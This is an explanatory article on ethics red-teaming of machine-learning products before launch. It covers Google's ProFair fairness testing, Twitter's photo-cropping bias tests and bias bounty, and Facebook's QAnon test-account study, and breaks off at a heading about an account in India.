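# Red-teaming machine-learning products for social harms before launch

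## What an ethics red team does, and how it differs from a security red team

Before a product launches, an ethics red team looks for ways it could harm its users or society, including when everyone uses it as the maker intended. The name comes from computer security, where a red team imitates an attacker to find ways of breaking into a system or misusing it. Large technology companies began to form red teams for machine-learning products around 2019. The team's findings can inform an internal launch review, where the company decides whether to release the product and on what conditions.

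### From war games to machine learning

The "red" in "red team" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Red-teaming therefore includes both imitating an enemy and questioning a plan, and ethics red-teaming owes at least as much to the second.

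Computer security adopted the practice of playing the attacker. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" to do much the same.

Makers of machine-learning products adopted the method after some public embarrassments. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes incidents including Google's image-recognition software tagging photographs of Black people as "gorillas" and Microsoft's chatbot Tay denying the Holocaust. Google soon began checking for problems before launch. *How This Google Team Is Trying to Make the Company's Products More Inclusive* (Abril, 2019) describes a group of employees who tested the company's voice assistant before its 2016 introduction to make sure it could handle questions about race and gender.

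At a conference in Las Vegas in 2019, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called for red teams against AI bias in general. She urged organisations to put people in the room whose job is to think about what could go wrong. Scammell reported her examples in *Should AI Use Red Teams?*. In one, a teenager innocently searches YouTube for a question about men and feminism, and the site nudges the teenager towards misogynistic videos because controversial videos draw more engagement. In another, recruitment software reproduces the sexism of human employers.

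The term spread much further after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for chatbots and image generators, red-teaming came to mean provoking the model into undesired or incorrect responses. President Biden wrote red-team tests into an executive order in October 2023, since rescinded. Most recent literature concerns these generative products, while Tufekci's two examples involve older and less conspicuous kinds of software.

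### The products and the harms

Recommender systems choose and order what each user sees, such as the feed of a social network or the next video on a video site. Hiring tools score, rank or screen job applicants. Both make a very large number of small decisions about people, and most of those decisions look unremarkable on their own.

Three harms matter most for these products. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, which happens when personalisation software learns what they click on and offers more of it. The narrowing can be harmless, as in a feed full of bread recipes, so a tester has to decide which kinds count as harms. A rabbit hole is a worse case, in which successive recommendations become more extreme or more concentrated on one harmful theme. Misinformation amplification is the extra reach that a ranking system gives false content compared with a stated baseline,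 such as a chronological feed. The baseline is essential for isolating the ranking's effect, because all of a false post's million views may have come from its author's followers.

Demographic bias is the third harm, and it has several competing definitions. The simplest is demographic parity, the condition that a system selects or favours members of different groups at equal rates. For a hiring tool and two groups A and B:

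P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women to the next round. The selection rates, 0.40 and 0.30, are unequal, so the tool violates parity. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio for women is 0.75. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

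Parity is easy to compute, but it is also easy to dispute as a measure of fairness. If the records show that 40 of the men and 30 of the women meet the job's requirements, a tool that selects exactly those people makes no errors but still fails parity. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the requirements are sound and whether men and women had the same chance to meet them. A bad system can also satisfy parity, for example by choosing 40 percent of the men through careful assessment and 40 percent of the women at random.

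### Where the two kinds of team part

A security red team plays an attacker who wants to steal data, take control of a machine or make a chatbot give up dangerous instructions. An ethics red team often plays an ordinary user, like Tufekci's teenager, who isn't attacking anything. Google draws a related distinction in a guide for developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, between test questions that are explicitly adversarial, meant to trick the model, and those that look innocuous but touch on sensitive matters such as health, finance or religion. Testers who think only about attackers are likely to neglect the second kind. In a review of the field, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that treating the threat as a malicious actor sidelines structural harms, such as language models that reinforce racial stereotypes or marginalise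 dialects.

The two kinds of team also need different evidence. A security tester needs only one success and doesn't have to know how often the attack would work. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to "stress test" their systems* opens with Amanda Minnich of Microsoft's red team attacking a machine-learning system that belonged to a partner of the company. She tried to confuse it with a single image, then with several, and finally gained control by replaying a sequence of images in a constant loop. For an ethics red team, a single false video in a feed or a single rejected applicant proves very little about the system that produced it.

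If the hiring tool favoured neither sex overall, a gap at least as large as 40 against 30 in two groups of 100 would still appear by chance about one time in seven. With 400 against 300 in two groups of 1,000, the rates are the same, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. Ethics testers therefore need many cases and a comparison. For a feed, they can use test accounts (also called sock puppets), which a researcher or a program operates to record what the system recommends. A company can also run an A/B test, in which it gives randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compares what they do.

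Ethics red teams also find it harder than security red teams to establish what counts as a failure. When an outsider takes control of a system, its owner and the tester agree that something has gone wrong, but people seldom agree in this way about social harms, as the dispute over demographic parity shows. Gillespie and colleagues observe that red teams have had to develop their own lists of harms, and that the major AI companies rarely discuss how they decide what to include. They compare this with the early days of content moderation on social media, when staff relied on gut feeling and platforms underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Careful procedure only partly helps. Google warns that raters may label the same output differently because of their background, knowledge or beliefs.

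A security flaw can usually be patched without changing the product's purpose. Some social harms can be too, but others come from the training data or from the goal the system pursues. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes both a patchable harm and one rooted in the training data in its image generator, Imagen. Reviewers worried about deepfakes and stereotypes, so Google at first blocked all images of people, even for internal testers. After the testers complained, researchers generated 20,000 synthetic images of human faces and showed that an existing classifier could identify the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed images of people as long as no photorealistic face appeared. This filter reduced the risk of confusion with real individuals but did not address stereotypes. Small internal assessments found that Imagen, which Google had trained on largely uncurated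 web material, tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release it at that time. If a recommender system promotes misleading videos because it maximises viewing time, the remedy is to change what it maximises, but the company's income may depend on viewing time.

The two kinds of team also need testers with different knowledge. A security red team needs the technical skill to break into a system, which technology companies have, while an ethics red team needs people who can recognise a slur in another language or an insulting assumption about a religion. Gillespie and colleagues think employee testers often lack this knowledge because their employers neither ask for it nor reward it. Employees may also be unable to refuse an assignment or raise concerns in public. Outsiders have more freedom but usually less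 access. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, lists who should take part among its open questions of method.

### Where they overlap

The two kinds of red team differ in emphasis, and real cases can involve the concerns of both. Tay was ordinary software in public use, but it wrote racist and sexist messages because of how users interacted with it. Groups that coordinate fake accounts to push a false story up a feed are attackers in the security sense, and the harm they do is social.

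Some companies assign both kinds of work to one team. Microsoft's team is overseen by its AI Red Team Board, a group of executives from different parts of the company. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a member of the team, told Tech Brew that it looks for any way to make a system fail, whether through the model, the training data, the underlying software or the larger system around them. That brief is broad enough to include social harm, but his examples all concerned security or privacy: vulnerabilities in open-source software, theft of a model, models that reveal private information and the reconstruction of private training data. A joint team can catch a problem like Tay that two separate teams might each leave to the other, but a broad mandate does not guarantee that social harms get an equal share of the work.

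Google has kept the functions further apart. In a statement for the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company described an AI Red Team that simulates attackers and a separate Content Adversarial Red Team that looks for weaknesses before launch. A third group did Google's longest-documented work on fairness.

### Google's ProFair procedure

ProFair stands for proactive algorithmic product fairness testing. According to the Google blog profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Gennai founded the product fairness testing team while she led user research in the Trust and Safety division, and in 2018 she established the Responsible Innovation team that later housed ProFair. ProFair's staff did not come mainly from engineering. *Meet 3 women who test Google products for fairness* profiles a program manager who had once wanted to be a librarian and two analysts who had wanted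 to be lawyers, one of whom had studied Middle East Studies and Spanish. The analysts designed tests, ran them before launch and taught other employees to do the same. Google reported that by late 2022, 423 trained volunteers in 98 offices supplemented their work.

Anne Peckham, the program manager, described the steps to Tech Brew. Google's worked exercise for outside developers, *Product Fairness Testing for Developers*, follows nearly the same order. It tests WikiDialog, a collection of 11 million computer-generated conversations that developers might use to build conversational search.

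The team starts with the use case and the users, both intended and unintended. WikiDialog's direct users are researchers and model builders, but a slanted question in the data could affect the large and varied public that their models may reach.

Testers next take sensitive characteristics, such as age, class, gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, and turn each one into a specific failure to look for. One failure the exercise lists for gender is a generated question that describes women's competence, appearance, occupation or temperament negatively.

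The testers then gather material likely to expose those failures, which Peckham called an adversarial data set. The exercise uses a sample of 1,115 conversations because nobody can read all 11 million. Searching for sensitive words alone returns too many harmless matches, so the exercise searches for terms for a group of people that occur together with a negative adjective or a stereotype. It also discards any word that already appeared in the half of the conversation the model was given, so that the model is judged only on what it introduced.

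A live session, in which several people try to break the product together, can supplement or replace the data set. When one of them sees a worrying result, the others try to reproduce it in different ways, which helps show whether it is a one-off or part of a pattern.

In the evaluation, a person checks each suspicious item against one question. For WikiDialog, the question is whether the conversation contains a generated question that perpetuates unfair bias against historically marginalised people. The exercise shows the first eight matches, all of which Google treats as potentially unfair. Some are hard to defend, such as a question about whether a named musician thought African Americans were lazy. Others are less clear, such as "What other verses promote violence?" Google counts this question as associating Islam with violence, although a reader might want to see the passage before agreeing.

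Mitigation is the last step, and the ProFair staff work on it with the team that submitted the product. For WikiDialog, the remedy is to delete the offending conversations. The possible remedies Peckham listed for products were more representative training data, a model card (a short public document on a model's intended use and testing), clearer controls for consumers, and a focus group of users.

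The exercise also shows the weaknesses of this kind of procedure. Reviewers see only the output that the word list flags, so they don't learn about any bias it misses. Google acknowledges that the list of characteristics centres on the United States and that testers may overlook unfairness elsewhere or in other languages.

A red-team project at Google or Microsoft typically took one and a half to three months, Peckham and Siva Kumar told Tech Brew. Both companies declined to say what share of projects received this level of testing or how those projects were chosen. At least one team, the Google Translate researchers who built a data set for measuring gender bias, requested fairness testing itself. If such requests were common, the most careful teams might have received the most scrutiny, but outsiders can't check this without that information.

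ProFair's later history is only partly documented. In 2022 Google moved Responsible Innovation into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. In April 2024 its chief executive, Pichai, told staff in the memo *Building for our AI future* that the company was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and had recently moved "other responsibility teams" to Trust and Safety. He did not name ProFair, but an undated job advertisement, *ProFair Analyst, Trust and Safety*, suggests that the programme also moved to Trust and Safety and turned to Google's flagship generative AI products. A month after the memo, Google still described adversarial testing "for safety and fairness" in *End-to-end responsibility* (2024).

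The name ProFair does not appear in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. Google reported there that its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, and described red-teaming as simulating how malicious actors might misuse its systems. ProFair may have merged into that team or continued without publicity. Either way, Google's public descriptions of its red-teaming are now closer to the security model and focus less on ordinary users. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Google planned another reorganisation for early September, and that some people inside the company feared for the independence of the team involved. The plan was to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, closer to Google's lobbying and policy work. That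 team was in a different part of Google from Trust and Safety, so the change may not have affected whatever remains of ProFair.

### Red-teaming, auditing and risk assessment

Companies and regulators also use auditing and risk assessment, and they often blur these terms with red-teaming. Red teams search for failures, auditors measure a system against a standard, and risk assessors judge how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

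A red team testing a tool that screens applications for a large employer might try unusual but honest applications and discover that the tool rejects an otherwise strong candidate because of a two-year gap for childcare. This shows that the failure can happen, but not how often, because the testers chose their cases to provoke failures. Google likewise notes that ordinary evaluation data mirrors the inputs a product will meet in use, while adversarial data deliberately does not. A bias audit, usually done or checked by an outside party, would compute the selection rate for each group across all applicants and compare the impact ratios with a threshold such as four-fifths. It would measure rates only for the groups and outcomes named in the standard, so an audit by sex and race might never reveal the problem with childcare gaps. In a risk assessment, assessors would use both results and consider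 how many applicants have such gaps, how a wrongful rejection would harm them, and whether the employer should fix, restrict or abandon the tool.

Red-teaming is best done before an audit, because it is one way to find out what the auditor needs to measure. In practice, the boundaries between red-teaming and other kinds of evaluation are loose. Siva Kumar described his red team's work as top-to-bottom risk assessment, and Google treats red-teaming and adversarial testing as the same thing.

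### The complaint that testers look only at the model

The main criticism of AI red-teaming is that it examines models and neglects the social systems in which people use them. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) argues that the method works well for specific vulnerabilities in a technical system but cannot effectively assess the harms that arise once AI is used in society. Majumdar and colleagues agree, and blame a departure from the military tradition of questioning plans. They argue that companies test what they have already built, when the most useful questions come earlier.

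Their alternative combines micro-level red-teaming, which examines the model, with macro-level red-teaming, which examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who stands to gain or lose, and what the system must never do. For a hiring tool, the team might ask whether past hiring decisions are a good guide to future ones before anyone trains a model on them. A tester who receives the finished tool three months before launch can still raise the question, but changing the tool in response is harder by then.

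Majumdar and colleagues themselves supply part of a good reply. They argue that much of what is now called red-teaming is routine checking, which companies could structure and automate with established methods from computer security, and they would rather keep the term for open-ended critical work. Standard tests are easy to repeat after every update and allow comparisons between products. Selection rates by group are an obvious candidate because they are always calculated the same way. A company that automated such checks could free its testers to work on questions that nobody has thought to standardise.

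This answers the critics fairly well for a hiring tool, although recruiters still decide what to do with the scores. It answers them less well for a feed, because a filter bubble forms over days or weeks as the software and the user respond to each other. A fixed list of inputs to a model with no history of that user will not reproduce the bubble, so testers would have to simulate the user as well or wait for real users.

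Neither approach determines what happens to the findings. Gillespie and colleagues note that some critics regard red-teaming as "security theater", a performance that hides reckless releases. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not act on every risk its testers identify, but they expect it to track and rank the problems, make repairs, and check that the repairs cause no new problems. They regard red-teaming without those steps as performative. When a company keeps both its findings and its criteria private, outsiders can seldom tell whether its red-teaming is performative.

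## Twitter's photo cropping: a bias test passed before launch and a bias found after it

Twitter, now called X, disclosed more than most companies about how it tested its photo-cropping software. The software passed a bias test before its launch in 2018 but failed a much larger one in 2021, after users had complained. Twitter described both tests and released its code for the later one. The software could cause harm without an attacker, whenever someone posted a picture of two people.

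### How the crop worked

Twitter cropped photos in the timeline so that users could see more posts at a glance. At first it centred each preview on the most prominent face its software could find. Twitter announced a replacement in January 2018, explaining that the face detector often missed faces and sometimes detected faces that weren't there. The new software predicted saliency, which is how likely a viewer is to look at a given part of an image. Researchers measure saliency with eye trackers, and Twitter trained a neural network on the resulting recordings.

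Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), describe the procedure in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. The model predicts a saliency score for each point on a grid laid over the image. A cropping program then trims either the width or the height until the image has the required shape, keeping the highest-scoring point inside the frame. If the scores on the left and right sides are nearly symmetrical, the program crops around the centre instead. It repeats this for each preview shape that different devices need.

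Because the program uses only the highest-scoring point, small differences in score can have large effects. Suppose a tall photo shows one person at the top, with a highest score of 0.81, and another at the bottom, with 0.80. If the preview has room for only one of them, it will show the person at the top every time anyone posts the photo. Yee and colleagues call this effect "argmax bias", after the mathematical operation that picks the option with the highest value. It matters most for widely shared photos, because many people then see a preview that leaves out the same person.

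### The test before launch and the complaints

Twitter tested its cropping software for bias before releasing it. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), testers compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and male faces with female ones. For each pair of groups, they ran 200 trials. In each trial they joined two faces into one image, in random order, and noted which face contained the point the model scored highest. If the model treated two groups alike, that point would fall on each about 100 times. The testers found no racial or gender bias, and Twitter released the crop to all its users.

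The complaints about Twitter's cropping began on September 18, 2020, with a post about Zoom, the video-conference software. According to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its 'racist' image cropping algorithm*, Zoom had failed to recognise the face of a Black colleague of Colin Madland, a PhD student, and had erased the colleague from a call. Madland, who is white, posted a picture of the two of them to illustrate the problem, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland.

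Other users ran experiments over the weekend. The programmer Tony Arcieri uploaded large collages of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell to see whom the preview would show, and it showed McConnell (Höppner, *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, 2020). Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias but that it had "more analysis to do" (NPR, *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern*, 2020).

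The machine-learning researcher Vinay Prabhu ran a more systematic test that same weekend, posting 92 images made from a database of standardised portraits. Gizmodo reported that the preview showed the Black face in 52 of them. This result ran against the complaints, but it was weak evidence either way, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four if there were no bias.

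In its October 1 post, Twitter still maintained that its analyses had shown no bias, but it conceded that it should have published the original test so that outsiders could repeat it. It promised a more rigorous analysis and less reliance on the model.

### The retest

The job went mainly to a group called Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META), which was unrelated to Facebook's parent company. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* describes a four-month investigation, whose findings Twitter published in May 2021.

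Yee and colleagues assembled 4,073 photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records many people's gender and ethnic group. After they dropped any combination of race and gender with fewer than 100 photos, four groups remained: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups. In each trial, they joined a random photo from each group side by side, ran the model on the combined image and noted where the highest point fell.

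If two groups were treated equally, the highest point would fall on each in 50 percent of draws. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that the results departed from this by 8 percentage points in favour of women over men and by 4 points in favour of white over Black people. The racial gap was 7 points among women and 2 among men. The complaints about race were therefore right on average, but users had also complained that the crop favoured men over women, and the retest found the opposite.

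Whether such gaps count as a failure depends on how much inequality the tester will tolerate. Yee and colleagues use what amounts to the impact ratio, but they don't say how far below 1 it may fall. The overall racial split of 54 to 46 gives a ratio of 0.85, and the gender split of 58 to 42 gives 0.72. If Twitter had used the four-fifths rule from hiring, the racial gap would have passed and the gender gap would have failed.

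With 10,000 draws, chance accounts for only about one percentage point in either direction, so even the 2-point gap among men was statistically significant. But that margin applies only to this collection, which had just 213 photos of white women, so each one appeared about 47 times in a typical comparison. More draws would have made the figures more precise but would not have shown whether celebrity portraits resemble the pictures people post. The retest also covered fewer groups than the test before launch, because it made no comparisons with Indian or Asian faces.

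In a variant of the experiment, Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining them, then compared the two photos' highest scores. The advantage for women remained, but the advantage for white women over Black women shrank, and the racial gap among men reversed in favour of Black men. The racial gap therefore depended partly on how the model scored two people in the same picture. The complaints concerned pictures of two people, so the joined version was the relevant test, and a tester who scored faces separately could have missed the problem.

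Yee and colleagues suggest that the model may respond to high contrast, such as light skin against a dark background. They add that this would not excuse the disparity.

### Could the first test have missed the bias?

Small trials often miss small effects. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and the number of trials is enough to estimate this probability. The calculation below, which comes from neither Twitter nor its critics, assumes the usual 5 percent significance level because Twitter did not say what threshold its testers used.

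If a model treats two groups alike, 200 trials will usually give a count near 100 for each. The difference is statistically significant only if one group's count is at least 115. The table applies this threshold to the rates Twitter found in 2021.

| Comparison in the 2021 retest | Rate for the favoured group | Chance that 200 trials would detect this rate | Trials needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
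| Women over men | 58% | about 6 in 10 | about 300 |
| White women over Black women | 57% | about 5 in 10 | about 400 |
| White people over Black people | 54% | about 2 in 10 | about 1,200 |
| White men over Black men | 52% | less than 1 in 10 | about 4,900 |

If the true rates before launch were the same as in 2021, the original test would have missed the overall racial gap about four times in five. It was more likely to detect the gender gap. It would have missed both about one time in three, so although it was more likely than not to find a gap, its finding neither is not surprising. The software needed no human judges, so a few thousand more trials would probably have cost Twitter very little.

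Low statistical power may explain why the first test found no bias, but the two tests also used different images. In *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"*, Prabhu complains that Twitter never said which faces it had used before launch or what scores they received. The original counts would help separate the two explanations. For instance, a count of 112 women to 88 men would fit a real gap that 200 trials were too few to confirm, while an even split would suggest that the results differed because the images did.

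The choice of images probably mattered. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested Twitter's released model on portraits of volunteers who had stated their own race and gender. They copied the format of the Obama and McConnell picture, which was very tall and narrow with a white gap between the faces. In 500 pairs of a white and a Black woman, the crop kept the white woman 409 times, or 82 percent, whereas Twitter had found 57 percent. In 500 pairs of a white and a Black man, it kept the white man 294 times.

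The portraits came from the same database that Prabhu had used in September 2020, when the preview showed the Black face slightly more often. Prabhu and colleagues report that changing the height-to-width ratio, lighting or background could transform the results, and warn that a company could exploit this to get the figures it wanted. This makes it hard to give a single rate of bias for the model. A tester has to choose pictures like the ones users post, and before launch Twitter may not have known which pictures would cause problems.

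### The male gaze

Users had also complained that the crop sometimes centred on a woman's chest or legs. Critics call this an algorithmic male gaze, after film theory's term for presenting women as objects for men to look at. To test for this, Yee and colleagues randomly selected 100 photos of men and 100 of women, all fairly tall images with more than one salient region. In each group, the algorithm cropped away from the head in at most three photos, because of something like a badge or the number on a sports jersey. Smaller samples of people with exposed skin gave similar results. Twitter reported finding no evidence of objectification.

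Prabhu and colleagues started from the complaints instead. They noticed that many of the pictures complained about were full-length photos of women on red carpets, in front of backdrops covered with company logos, so they collected 336 such photos. Twitter's crop centred on the body in 138 of them, or 41 percent. The share ranged from 19 to 79 percent across individual albums. Google's and Apple's cropping software almost always kept the face in the crop when tested on the same photos.

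The two results are compatible. Both teams concluded that the model was responding to text and logos, not bodies. Twitter had estimated how often the problem occurred in a general sample of celebrity photos, while the outsiders had looked for conditions that would provoke it, as a red team does. A low average rate does not lessen the harm to a woman whose head is cropped out of her red-carpet photo. Prabhu also found it odd that Twitter had not tested the pictures its users had posted as evidence, since it had easier access to them than anyone.

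### Why equal rates would not have settled the matter

Yee and colleagues argue that adjusting Twitter's model to show every group equally often, a standard known as demographic parity, would not have been enough. The main risk, in their view, was representational harm, which they define as harm from a depiction that reinforces the subordination of a group. They ask the reader to imagine a photo of two software engineers, one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned, and then to imagine that the two are criminals instead. Cropping out the darker-skinned person hides a success in the first case and spares that person an unflattering association in the second. Demographic parity treats the two crops as the same because it measures only how often people appear, not what their appearance means.

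The argument also applies to the male gaze. A viewer who sees a preview of a woman's torso doesn't know that the software was following a jersey number. Given the long history of such images, the viewer may reasonably take it as objectifying, so the preview can cause harm even when the mechanism behind it is innocent.

Yee and colleagues' deepest objection is to the assumption that every picture has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, that eye-tracking data can predict. The person who posts a photo may want to show something other than what the average viewer looks at first. Automated cropping takes that choice away from them, so the objection would apply even to a model with no disparity. It is more convincing for a public forum where people argue about race and politics than for a private photo album, and Yee and colleagues accept that automatic cropping could suit less sensitive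 settings.

The researchers compared several alternatives. Software could choose the centre of the crop at random, favouring more salient points, which would reduce the all-or-nothing effect but make previews unpredictable. Users could choose the centre themselves, but this would take extra effort for every photo. Showing the whole image requires no model and keeps the photo as the user uploaded it, but very long or wide pictures become too small to read.

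Twitter chose to show most photos whole. It began testing uncropped previews on phones in March 2021 and released them to everyone in May, along with a preview that showed users how a photo would appear before they posted it. The company concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". Twitter had already promised to reduce its reliance on the cropping model in October 2020, before it had the retest results, so the retest supported the change but did not prompt it. The website still used the model in summer 2021, after the phone apps had changed, and a spokeswoman told Tech Brew that retiring it was still "a work in progress".

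The problem was easy to fix by the standards of social media, because the crop was a convenience that the rest of the service could work without.

### The bias bounty

Yee told Tech Brew that the retest had been limited in scope and had reduced race to Black and white. Rumman Chowdhury, who became the team's director while the study was under way, proposed letting outsiders look for what it had missed. Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws, and she wanted to do the same for social harms. The team had about four weeks to organise the contest. The model's code was already public, which eased worries about trade secrets.

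Twitter (2021) called the contest the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties, could enter from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Contestants received the model and the cropping code and had to assess a harm, giving numbers and explaining why it mattered. Four judges from AI and computer security scored the entries, and Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty.

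Scoring was the hardest part to design, since people disagree about what counts as a social harm. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that the final scheme took account of the type of harm, its severity and the number of users affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised the decision to give points for explaining how a bias would hurt a community but criticised giving points for the number of people affected. Small groups can suffer the worst harms, and Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the scheme would discourage research on problems that affect trans people. The judges and the team partly acknowledged the scheme's limits by adding honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low to win.

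Twitter paid out $7,000 in five prizes. The first, worth $3,500, went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland. He generated artificial faces and altered them to raise their saliency scores. The changes often made a face look younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports his findings that lighter skin raised the score in 37 percent of cases, a more feminine look in a quarter and a younger look in 18 percent. His method has an advantage over comparing photos of different people because he could keep most of a face constant.

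The second prize, of $1,000, went to Halt AI, which the BBC's *Twitter algorithm prefers slimmer, younger, light-skinned faces* describes as a start-up from the University of Toronto. Its entry showed that the model's highest-scoring point in a group photo rarely fell on a person with white hair, and that the crop seldom featured people in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, founder of the organisation Taraaz Research, won $500 for showing that the crop was more likely to cut Arabic text than English text from memes. Twitter's review of the contest listed two further $1,000 winners. One found that the model gave higher scores to emojis with lighter skin. The other, closer to a security finding, showed that anyone could avoid the crop by adding padding around a picture.

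The preference for lighter-skinned and more feminine faces was consistent with what Twitter's retest had already found. The findings on age, body shape, disability and Arabic script went beyond the retest, which had compared people only by race and gender. More than 30 individuals and teams entered the contest, and Kendra Clarke of the ethics team said that finding the same biases "would have taken us a year". The contest was therefore a good way to discover what to measure, but it came too late to affect the launch. It took place more than three years after the crop's release and three months after Twitter had begun to retire it. Twitter said it would use the scoring scheme in its internal risk assessments of other models.

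In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril calls the cropping model relatively unimportant and notes that outsiders could already test it by posting pictures from a dummy account. He argues that opening the software that ranks the timeline or matches users with advertisements would have been a much bigger step. He also thinks the prizes were too small. The total prize fund equalled about two weeks of a software engineer's wages, and roughly 25 entrants received nothing, while the average payment for a single security flaw exceeded $10,000. He thinks companies pay well for security because customers and regulators demand it, and that bias bounties will stay small until regulators create similar pressure.

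The complaint about money is hard to answer. The complaint about the choice of model is fair in that a low-stakes model limited what the contest could achieve, but such a model was also a sensible place to test an untried scoring scheme. Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent programme, which might have covered more important systems.

### The end of the team

The ethics team went on to other work, including a study of whether the timeline amplified some political parties more than others. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Chowdhury later said the team had been "rightfully worried" about the change (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023). She thought such work was scientific but that many people mistook it for part of a liberal political agenda. According to Business Insider, the team published a paper on bias in content moderation three weeks before the takeover, through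 a service that did not require prior peer review, and rushed out several more at around the same time.

About a week after Musk took over Twitter, he dismissed all but one member of its AI ethics team, including Chowdhury. "The team is gone," wrote Joan Deitchman, one of its former managers, in a post reported by Gizmodo (2022). The last member left later that November. Fortune (2023) listed the cut among several at technology companies that were trying to save money and had come to see AI ethics research as unnecessary. Bias bounties continued elsewhere. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence later offered $10,000 in prizes for a contest about language models.

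## Facebook's test accounts and Meta's launch reviews

Twitter could retire its photo crop because the rest of the service worked without it. Facebook's recommendations of groups and pages were harder to give up because they kept people on the site longer, which brought in more advertising money. In 2019, Facebook researchers used test accounts to find out where these recommendations led. The recommendations had already been in public use for years, so Facebook could use the findings to change them but not to delay their launch.

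The public learned of the tests in October 2021, the month Facebook renamed itself Meta. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Facebook called the leaked research a "curated selection" that did not fairly represent its work, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. Brian Boland, an executive who left the company in 2020, told CBS News that the documents matched his experience there.

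### Carol's journey to QAnon

The best-known of these studies, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", dates from July 2019. QAnon is the false conspiracy theory that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of paedophiles in the Democratic Party. A Facebook researcher created an account for Carol Smith, an invented 41-year-old woman in North Carolina with strongly conservative but not extremist views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) reports that Carol preferred mainstream news sources like Fox News, followed humour groups that mocked liberals, embraced Christianity and was a fan of Melania Trump.

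Haugen explained the method to congressional staff in the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021). The tester starts with an account that has no friends and a few moderate interests, then clicks on the content, follows the pages and joins the groups that Facebook suggests. The researcher who created Carol made at least one exception and did not join a QAnon-linked group that Facebook recommended, having imagined Carol as someone with no natural interest in conspiracy theories.

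Within a day, Facebook was suggesting pages that the researcher called "quite troubling" and polarising. By the second day, the suggestions included conspiracy material and the QAnon-linked group. In less than a week, Facebook made an explicit QAnon recommendation, after others whose connection to QAnon was only implicit. A week into the test, Carol's feed contained graphic images, the false story about Barack Obama's birthplace and posts linking the Clintons to the murder of a former state senator. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that after three weeks the researcher described the feed as "a constant flow of misleading, polarizing and low-quality content".

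Carol's feed deteriorated even though she had turned down the QAnon group, so a user could end up with extreme content without accepting the most extreme suggestion. But the researcher had to guess what a woman like Carol would refuse, and a colleague repeating the test might have guessed differently.

Much of the material came from groups run from abroad or by administrators who had already broken Facebook's rules on automated accounts. Several groups also shared administrators, which Haugen took as a sign of coordination. Facebook could have used this information to filter many of the groups without ruling on whether any particular post was true, for example by no longer recommending groups whose administrators had a record of violations.

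Haugen blamed the wider pattern on the software's goal, which was to maximise engagement, including likes, comments and reshares. Anger is easier to provoke than other emotions, she said, so extreme groups tend to draw more engagement, and the software used engagement as a measure of a group's quality. She also thought the software relied too heavily on Carol's known interests. A recommender system has to balance exploiting those interests against exploring new ones, and Carol's group suggestions soon became entirely political and right-leaning. A system that explored more might have suggested groups on other subjects, such as gardening.

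### The account in India

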